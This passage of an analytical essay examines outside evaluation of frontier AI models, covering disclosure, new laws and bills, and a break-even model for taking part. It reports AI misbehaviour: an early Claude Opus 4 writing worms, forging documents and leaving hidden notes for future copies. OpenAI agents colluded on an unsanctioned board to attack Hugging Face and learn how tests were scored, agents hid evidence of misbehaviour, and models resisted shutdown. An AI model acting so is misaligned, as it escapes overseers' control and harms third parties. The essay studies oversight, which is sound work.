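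Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Even so, the added scores make the model look like a match for specialists rather than a modest upgrade.

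### What developers say outside testing is for

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI called outside testing "an additional layer of validation." It named the evaluators of o3, listed what each had tested, and said the longest period of access was more than two weeks. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered yes, but said it intended to share its model with organizations it preferred not to name, so readers cannot check its answer.

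In its November 2025 post on outside testing, OpenAI said that such work protects against blind spots and "self-confirmation" and informs decisions about deployment. The clearest example is gpt-oss, where advice from outside reviewers changed the final experiments. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version that refused nothing and to judge how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included their judgements in its overall assessment for release. It gives no example of an outside finding that delayed or stopped a release, but it did fix the jailbreak that the AI Security Institute had found in GPT-5.5.

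The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three purposes of outside work. An outsider may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim by a different method of its own, or supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for the company's internal use. The Forum notes that the third purpose is less about evaluating safety claims. A launch post can easily blur these purposes. If a developer writes only that it "worked with" a biosecurity organization, readers may assume that the organization independently checked the developer's assessment when it actually helped produce it.

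The Forum also expects good reviewers to notice when developers claim more than their data supports, or treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Critics call this mistake safety-washing, but the industry's guidance applies to the developer's technical case for safety, while the critics are mostly worried about the announcement.

### Papers, grants and artists

Developers also point to joint research and funding as evidence that they act responsibly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic partners, announced more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund to support outside researchers. The companies described the fund as an important part of fulfilling their promise to the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The grants may well lead to useful discoveries, but they had not produced any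 when the fund was announced, so any comfort the public took from it then was based on the companies' apparent intentions.

Joint papers provide actual findings, which readers can apply too widely. When OpenAI and Apollo Research published their work on anti-scheming training in 2025, OpenAI reported that the training had cut covert actions in a version of o3 from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. OpenAI included the main caveat, that the model's growing ability to recognize tests might explain part of the improvement. But the result was for a specially trained version, so a customer who took it as a measurement of the o3 on sale would have been wrong even after reading the caveat.

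The most public complaint about this kind of credit came from artists. In 2024 OpenAI gave several hundred of them free early access to Sora, its video generator, in return for testing and feedback. That November a group of them put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora, with an open letter accusing OpenAI of "art washing". They wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers and red-teamers, but that they were doing unpaid work for a company valued at $150 billion. They added that the programme seemed more about publicity than creative expression or criticism, and objected that OpenAI had to approve anything they made before they could share it. OpenAI suspended the early access within hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary and artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. It released Sora to the public about two weeks later.

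The artists' strongest complaint is about the approval rule. If a company chooses which videos people see, the public sees Sora's best results and hears that hundreds of artists are involved. However, the artists had accepted the terms, and some participants may have been happy with them. Most safety evaluators also can't protest by leaking access as the artists did. Leaking a video generator is a nuisance, but leaking an unreleased frontier model without safeguards could endanger people and would confirm developers' fears about outside access.

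### How audiences respond

Some readers notice when outside testing is missing. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Fortune (2025) asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, got no answer, and reported the lack of information as a failing. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, Google published a card on 16 April that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments.

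Economic theory predicts that such suspicion will push companies to disclose more. That may have happened here, although the dates alone don't prove that criticism caused the change. But the disclosure was only four words long, and nobody could verify it. If journalists and politicians mainly ask whether outside testing took place, a company can satisfy them just by mentioning it. The parliamentarians' letter shows that at least some lawmakers wanted more than a mention.

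Journalists who write about a test itself often keep its caveats. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the main problem with METR's measurement in its headline. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's time horizon estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, and added that the figure dropped to 27 minutes at 80%. It also included METR's warning that the upper end of the estimate was probably noise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reported the AI Security Institute's finding that the model was modestly worse at cyberattacks than Mythos 5.

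Readers of these specialist publications are probably harder to mislead than most. News coverage of a launch emphasizes different information. VentureBeat's article on Opus 5.5 opened with the model's price and benchmark scores, which matter more to many buyers than whether METR had 10 or 20 days to evaluate the model.

Lawmakers sometimes hear from evaluators directly. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. Senators who read it were more likely to learn what outside work can show than those who heard Altman mention audits in 2023. Neither event shows what the senators came to believe or whether it affected a vote.

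Experiments on AI labels give more direct evidence that outside approval raises trust. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. A sentence about METR in a launch post could have a smaller effect, because it doesn't certify that the system has met a standard. The study also didn't measure whether the extra trust was justified. People may be right to prefer a certified system to an uncertified one.

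The least tested of the three premises in the argument about unearned legitimacy is therefore the second, that audiences read more into outside work than it showed. The false belief that METR audited GPT-4 is good evidence that such misreadings happen. It doesn't show how common they are, or whether they are worse among hospital purchasing managers than among AI researchers, who also held that belief.

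Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could show one group of buyers the launch post's sentence about METR, a second group METR's own summary, and a third group nothing about outside testing, then ask all three how likely Opus 5.5 is to deceive its users or make errors in patient records. METR's summary did not address either risk, so a lower estimate in the first group than in the third would suggest unearned trust. The first group might reasonably reply that a company willing to invite METR is probably more careful in other ways too. But the second group would also know about the invitation, so if they were more worried than the first group, the likely reason would be the caveats the launch post left out.

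## Do outside evaluators make binding rules less likely?

Even an honest, clearly described test could do harm if it persuaded lawmakers that voluntary testing was enough. The critic who reported that insiders fear losing access to models makes the most general version of this argument. This critic thinks outside evaluation should get no more money and perhaps stop, because evaluations matter only if the law forbids dangerous releases, and they draw effort away from passing such a law. The critic also argues that evaluations leave the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that their work is safe, and that because evaluators rarely mention human extinction, people assume the situation is not urgent.

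The critic advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and openly recommends it as a better use of the money. That is a reason to check the critic's claims but not to dismiss them, since evaluators have at least as much at stake in the opposite conclusion. Most of the claims are about matters of fact, though who should carry the burden of proof is mostly a question of values. It is easy to look up what the law requires, but much harder to find out whether evaluators have displaced campaigners or how listeners interpret the evaluators' silence.

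### What the law requires

The critic's point about law draws on Apollo Research's explanation of how evaluations reduce risk, which assumed that regulations would require independent outside audits and action when an evaluation found something worrying. The critic answers that no such regulation exists, and believes that no outside evaluation has ever led to a model being blocked, delayed or restricted. Several readers objected that the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea all have laws on AI. But a law on AI helps the evaluators' case only if it gives outside assessment some role, and existing laws differ a good deal on this.

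The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, but doesn't require outside evaluators. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to in 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

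California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the means to verify what the companies report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and, for each new frontier model, how far outside evaluators took part, though a developer can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach, and neither law requires an annual audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

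Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party each year to check that they comply with the act. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a first violation would cost even the smallest covered company no more than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Developers also hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants did under the old system in Gujarat. A finding that a company complied with the act also doesn't necessarily mean that its models are safe.

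*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of outside assessment | Does release depend on an outside verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluators test for serious risks, with exceptions | No. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable |
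| SB 53 (California) | Law | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | No annual audit | No |
| Illinois act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed private organizations verify companies' safety frameworks | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Private organizations verify models | Yes. Each advanced model would need approval |
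| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or public use | The Commerce Secretary could block a model |

The critic is therefore right that no American statute yet makes a release depend on what an outside evaluator finds. Practice may be ahead of the statutes, since Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's approval system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals that would test models before companies use them internally, and Apollo's chief executive expects a misaligned model to first cause harm during internal use. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and it has one Republican backer. Congress has been slow with milder measures too. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor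 by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Evaluations can be useful even without a law. OpenAI fixed the jailbreak that the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, though no law required it to. Law matters most when acting on a finding would mean giving up a release, because the developer then has a strong reason to ignore the finding.

### Displacing law or preparing for it

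Evaluators could hold back legislation by taking money and staff that campaigners would otherwise get, or by giving officials a reason to wait. Many funders of evaluation would not pay for campaigning, which weakens the argument about money. METR's backers, for example, include the British government's AI Security Institute, which could hardly finance a campaign to ban superintelligence. However, a philanthropist worried about extinction could fund either evaluation or campaigning, and a researcher could choose a career in either.

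Readers who defended the evaluators argued that having them makes laws easier to pass. A rule needs somebody who can carry it out, and lawmakers find it easier to require an existing practice than to invent a new one. Lawmakers could instead create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the technical details later, but this takes more political will, and the agency might stall and achieve little.

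Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have cited existing evaluators in making the case for it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, name METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio to show that much of the necessary expertise already exists. They argue that there is still no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification.) Similarly, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the suggestion of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies and called for legislation to require this at all of them. He introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later.

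Some people who test models also campaign for binding rules. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that has tested developers' safeguards, signed a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026 with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. The signatories called voluntary commitments insufficient and wrote that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". A Transluce employee helped write *Trust but Verify*, which urges California to strengthen its system of outside assessment.

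The evaluators' findings seem to have mattered less than the fact that the evaluators exist. The letter to the Senate bases its case on AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts and cites no evaluator's results. Freedman and Hadfield begin with the attack on Hugging Face and with Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three outside companies, which Anthropic discovered only months later when it reviewed its records. The companies chose to reveal both. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to another company announcement, Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and its president's testimony to the Senate are partial exceptions, but they also followed an incident.

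The critic acknowledges that ControlAI sometimes mentioned evaluators' studies, though they were much less useful to it than a 2023 statement in which leading experts warned of the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI now tends to cite a report by Palisade, an outside research group, on models resisting shutdown. So the critic objects less to outside testing than to evaluators who work as the developers' partners.

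Some cases also support the critic. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement, under which the federal government tested its models, so it was offering voluntary testing as a substitute for state regulation. California still passed SB 53 the following month.

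The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a more worrying case. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised internal controls and independent audits. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported the outcome as a decision to stick with self-regulation. The government therefore accepted the promise of outside audits, along with the other commitments, in place of a law, at least for now. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

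The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start before there are definite standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. For some months, all six companies could truthfully announce that they had an external safety auditor before any auditor had reached a conclusion. This could give the companies unearned legitimacy just as Congress was deciding whether to act.

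Audits can also help a weak law displace a stronger one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance as written. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this effort. Its sponsors presented independent audits as part of uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

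In September OpenAI backed the bill's audit requirement, the first time it had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already invites testers gives up little by accepting such a mandate, and it may gain a great deal if the same law frees it from dealing with fifty states. But this worry has become less pressing, because none of the three proposals before Congress in December, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

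Legislation advanced as voluntary testing spread, which makes it hard to believe that outside evaluators did much to stop it. In September 2024, when outside testing was still rare, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits, partly because he wanted rules grounded in evidence about what AI systems can do. Over the next two years, testing became more common, three states passed laws, and the bills in Congress became tougher. More capable models and alarming incidents probably drove both trends, so the timing doesn't show that evaluators made legislation more likely. A narrower claim, that a promised audit gives officials an excuse to put off a binding rule, fits the accord quite well.

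### Who has to prove what

The critic's burden-of-proof argument starts from the experts' 2023 warning. Experts still disagree about how likely extinction is, when the most dangerous systems might arrive and how to make them safe. The critic concludes that nobody should do research that might kill everyone until they can prove beyond doubt that it won't. Evaluators work on the opposite assumption, that development may continue until somebody shows a particular model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute has said it does not aim to designate any system as safe, so its tests cannot provide the proof the critic wants.

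One reader replied that evaluators did not put the burden on the public, because in common-law countries an activity is legal until lawmakers restrict it, so whoever wants regulation has to persuade them. The reader compared AI with medicines. American drug makers could once sell almost anything. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, each time after a drug disaster. The 1962 reform gave more power to an agency that already had experience reviewing drugs.

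I think this reply answers only half of the argument.

It explains how the law came to place the burden where it does, but the critic argues that the burden should lie elsewhere and that evaluators should say so.

In the simple model, a weak test suits a developer when the public has to prove danger, but is of little use when the developer has to prove safety. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a serious hazard, and that a regulator sees every finding. If the regulator can block a release only when a test finds a hazard, a weak test (d = 0.3) lets 70% of hazardous models through. If the developer must instead show that the risk is below 2%, the weak test is not enough, because a model that passes it still has a 7.2% risk. The developer would need a test that catches at least 82% of hazards.

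Either rule would need evaluators. MONITOR would require approval before release, which moves much of the burden to the developer, and it relies on independent organizations to do the checking. Such a law would probably give private evaluators more work, so they are less likely to have a financial reason to oppose it. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would leave them with fewer models to test.

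The harder problem is that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, or the chance that a test would reveal the danger, nearly as precisely as the model assumes. If no test can show that the risk is low enough, a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban. No evaluation can settle the disagreement between the critic, who would welcome a ban, and people who expect great benefits from AI or think a ban would hand the lead to a less careful developer.

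### Silence about extinction

The critic argues that evaluators avoid the subject of extinction, citing web searches that returned no results for the word on the AI Security Institute's site, two on METR's and one on Apollo Research's. These counts understate how much evaluators say about extreme risks, because METR describes its mission as assessing catastrophic risks and writes at length about AI agents escaping human control. The choice of words may still matter, since a senator might not realize that "loss of control" could end in everyone's death. But the claim that people find the silence reassuring rests on the critic's own experience.

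Evaluators' explicit findings may reassure people more than their omissions do. METR, for example, judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low. Another reader of the critic's essay argued that telling people who know little about AI that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe may make them complacent, and that it could be kinder to share mainly the information that prompts action. The reader admitted that this was a shaky basis for decisions. Such selective sharing would also defeat its purpose, because people who knew that evaluators published only alarming results would discount them, just as Milgrom's buyers distrust a salesman who mentions only a product's good points. Evaluators can guard against complacency more honestly by stating which models a finding covers, as METR did when it limited its review to Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

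### Refusing hidden limits

A second critic, writing on LessWrong, wants outsiders to be less lenient with developers but makes a more modest demand of evaluators. The critic says evaluators should refuse work if the developer sets its scope and the public isn't told about the restriction. An evaluator could still accept three days to test a model's hacking ability if it could publish that the developer had allowed only three days and excluded other risks.

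This would help satisfy Milgrom's condition that buyers can tell when something is missing. To meet the demand, an evaluator offered OpenAI's sample contract, for example, would have to negotiate an exception to its confidentiality terms. METR would also have to relax its rule that staff should not confirm what access they lack, at least where the missing access limited the conclusions.

The same critic gave a 10% chance that any leading developer would give up its approval rights over outside evaluators' publications within a year. That looks too pessimistic, since four developers gave up those rights for METR's May 2026 report, although they kept control over their own non-public evidence.

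If an evaluator refuses, the developer may turn to a less demanding one or do without, and problems that it might have fixed may then go undetected. A small evaluator that refused alone would probably just lose the work, so the demand is more likely to succeed if several evaluators make it together. Lawmakers could also make the demand unnecessary. SB 53 already requires developers to report the extent to which outsiders took part, and California could also require them to report how long the outsiders had access, which version of the model they tested and which questions the developer ruled out.

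The critic recognizes that public pressure could lead companies to reveal less, especially if it fell mainly on the most open ones. A developer that invites no outside evaluators has no hidden limits on their work to criticize, so this pressure would reward secrecy unless people judged companies that skipped outside testing at least as harshly as those that allowed only narrow tests.

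## Is limited outside involvement better than none?

An evaluator that turns down a restrictive contract learns nothing about the model, and the developer can usually release the model anyway. This is a good reason to accept poor terms if the developer acts on the evaluator's findings or the public learns something from them. If neither happens, the developer can still cite the evaluator's involvement.

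### The case for taking part

According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 frontier system cards themselves. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones appeared in several developers' cards, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. If the more independent evaluators withdrew, developer-funded ones would make up a larger share of those left.

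Outsiders also catch mistakes that a company has little reason to look for. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found a badly designed survey and a miscounted answer. It also found that Anthropic had considered the danger of AI taking over research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before then. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low without later evidence, some of which came from METR's own tests of the model.

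UK AISI also sees an advantage in evaluators choosing which risks to examine. OpenAI describes outside evaluations more modestly, as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The difference matters because a developer may make no claim about a hazard it has overlooked.

Evaluators get better with practice, and they can get some of that practice only inside a developer. In July 2026 METR set out the questions that an outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents should answer and the access it might need. Within a month its staff had carried out such an investigation at OpenAI. METR has also gained experience inside companies by testing the systems that monitor their internal agents. Customers never see these systems, so nobody could learn to test them by using public models. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems, and METR published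 the results in March. In October it published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with someone from Redwood Research.

Each project can also help an evaluator negotiate better terms for the next. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. Five days before it appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team employee-like access, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. For the assessment that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right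 to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

More access did not mean that the public saw more of the evidence, since Anthropic cut a great deal from the deeper review and nothing from the lightweight one. Precedent can also work against evaluators, because once a respected organization has accepted three working days, a developer can call that normal. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

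### An early version of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 to the public or use it inside the company. Anthropic had given Apollo this version to test, and Apollo put it in situations where deception would help it achieve a goal that its instructions strongly urged it to pursue. The model schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against using the model even though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

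When Anthropic launched a later version that May, it published Apollo's advice in the system card. It explained that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that further training had largely fixed this. Anthropic's own testers had seen much the same behaviour, so the company might well have fixed it without Apollo. Anthropic relied on its own tests when it said that the final version was no more deceptive than other public models. Customers therefore had to rely on Anthropic's word about the version they could buy, since Apollo's opinion was about the early one.

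The advice still showed how badly a frontier model could behave before its developer had finished training it. It also showed that an evaluator could give a developer very unwelcome advice and see it published.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During internal testing at OpenAI, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the usual pre-deployment tests gave outside evaluators little view of such internal risks.

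The outside investigators published their report on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) emphasized that working together let the agents pursue goals they could not have achieved individually. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers. This matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection for the answers would leave that motive in place.

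METR's president gave the Senate written testimony on the incident five weeks later. In October METR argued that companies should treat their tools for monitoring AI agents as critical to security, because the agents were starting to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details of the attack had shaken the field.

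It is hard to say how much of this was due to METR's report and how much to the attack itself, since Congress was already interested. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he led dozens of members in demanding more information from both companies on 10 August, more than two weeks before METR published. On 2 September Casar judged both companies' answers insufficient. By then the members could at least compare OpenAI's answer with an account by people outside the company.

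### AI research at Anthropic

The METR assessment published on 5 November had the clearest effect on public debate. A small team spent 11 weeks finding out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

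METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. It is also unclear how far the result applies to messier work without clear answers.

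The finding changed the minds of some experts, apparently including METR's team. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had already contained an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

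Outsiders could also use the assessment to check how Anthropic applied its own rules. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. That week Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic's more cautious wording is consistent with the lower estimates, but without METR outsiders would have had far less evidence to dispute it.

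NPR reported that the assessment prompted calls for new regulation of recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier" in September, so METR gave new evidence to an existing campaign. In early December, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but most of its best evidence was redacted because Anthropic wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work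 hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, pointing out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asking for a copy by 11 December.

This exchange supports taking part, even on imperfect terms. METR had said publicly that important evidence was missing, so the committee knew what to ask for. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred the redacted report to none.

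Outside work can also alarm the public too much. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) stated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. But METR's estimate was about well-defined tasks and compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

### How often do developers respond?

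Three well-known cases can't show what usually happens after an outside evaluator finds something. Casper, Singh and two colleagues looked for public evidence of what companies and governments had done about such findings. Their study for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026.

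The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant, but it probably leaves out hazards that the frameworks don't cover, such as errors in patient records.

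Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response. To count, a response had to be a measure such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

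These are poor results for anyone who expects publication alone to make companies act, but some companies may have acted without documenting it. OpenAI's announced fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak seems like a response the study would count. If OpenAI had made the same fix without announcing it, the finding would have been among the 86% without a documented response. Companies have reasons not to announce fixes, since describing a new safeguard can help attackers, and crediting an outsider draws attention to what the company's own testers missed.

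The study also can't show how developers treat findings they receive in private. If a developer fixes a hazard before the evaluator publishes, the final report may not mention it. The sample also includes academic work, and developers may respond more readily to evaluators they invited. But a documented response may not fix the problem. The documented response rate of 14% is therefore only a rough guide to how often outside findings make models safer.

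The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Even just requiring companies to say publicly what they did about each serious finding would resolve much of the uncertainty about the 154.

### A break-even rule

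A simple rule illustrates how much the response rate matters, though most of its numbers are invented. Suppose a model has a serious hazard. An outside evaluator finds it with probability d, and the developer then fixes it with probability r, so the hazard remains with probability 1 − dr. If it remains, it does more harm than it would have without the test, because people who trust the model too much use it more or check its work less. Let u be this proportional rise in harm.

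Expected harm with the test is then (1 − dr)(1 + u) times the expected harm without it. Taking part reduces expected harm when this product is below 1, or

u < dr / (1 − dr)

The chance that the AI model had a hazard in the first place mattered in the earlier Bayesian model, but it cancels out here because it affects both sides equally.

| Chance of finding the hazard (d) | Chance of a fix (r) | Taking part helps if excess trust raises harm by less than |
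|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 14% |

The case for taking part in a weak test is fairly strong if developers fix half of what outsiders find, because the evaluator then does more good than harm unless misplaced trust makes the remaining hazards at least 18% more damaging. If developers fix only 14%, the share of findings with a documented response in the Belfer Center study, that threshold falls to about 4%. For companies to have fixed half of the study's 154 significant findings, they would have had to fix about 65 without saying so. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check.

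Because d and r appear in the rule only as a product, doubling the chance of a fix helps as much as doubling the chance of finding the hazard. An evaluator that can't get another week with a model might do as much good by getting the developer to promise a response to each finding.

Nobody has measured u. The survey on certification labels measured trust and willingness to use AI systems, not harm. The value must also vary between audiences. It would be close to zero for a bank that runs its own tests regardless of METR's findings, but might be much higher for a small clinic that relies on the launch post.

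### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares an outside test with no test at all, but developers also test their own models, so d should be the chance that outsiders find a hazard the developer would have missed. If the developer would have found half of the hazards that outsiders find, d falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and with r at 0.5 the limit falls from 18% to 8%. Apollo's work on the early version of Claude Opus 4 may have overlapped with the developer's own testing in this way.

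Other omissions make taking part look worse than it is. A published warning lets customers protect themselves, but the rule assumes that people still trust a model too much after the evaluator publishes a hazard that the developer didn't fix. If the evaluator publishes every unfixed finding, and each warning removes the excess trust and reduces the harm by a quarter, the limit rises from 4% to about 15% with d at 0.3 and r at 0.14. The right to publish can therefore justify taking part even if the developer seldom fixes anything.

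Deterrence could matter just as much. A developer that expects outsiders to check its work may take more care beforehand, as the Gujarat factories apparently did when their auditors became more honest. If the prospect of a test prevents 10% of hazards, the 4% limit rises to about 16%. But a developer could also become less careful if it expects outsiders to catch its mistakes, which would lower the limit. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger in AI.

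Some costs and benefits extend beyond any single test. Evaluators learn skills they can use on later models, and a test can cause damage if the models escape. Outside work might also make binding laws more or less likely. A small change in the law could matter more than anything in the rule, which is a reason not to treat 4% or 18% as a precise boundary.

### What would happen if evaluators refused?

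Refusal by outside evaluators would work best if it damaged the developer's credibility. Google's silence about outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro drew criticism, but only after the release. xAI has released models without first commissioning any outside tests. Evidently, a developer can sell a frontier model without outside evaluators, at least while the law allows it.

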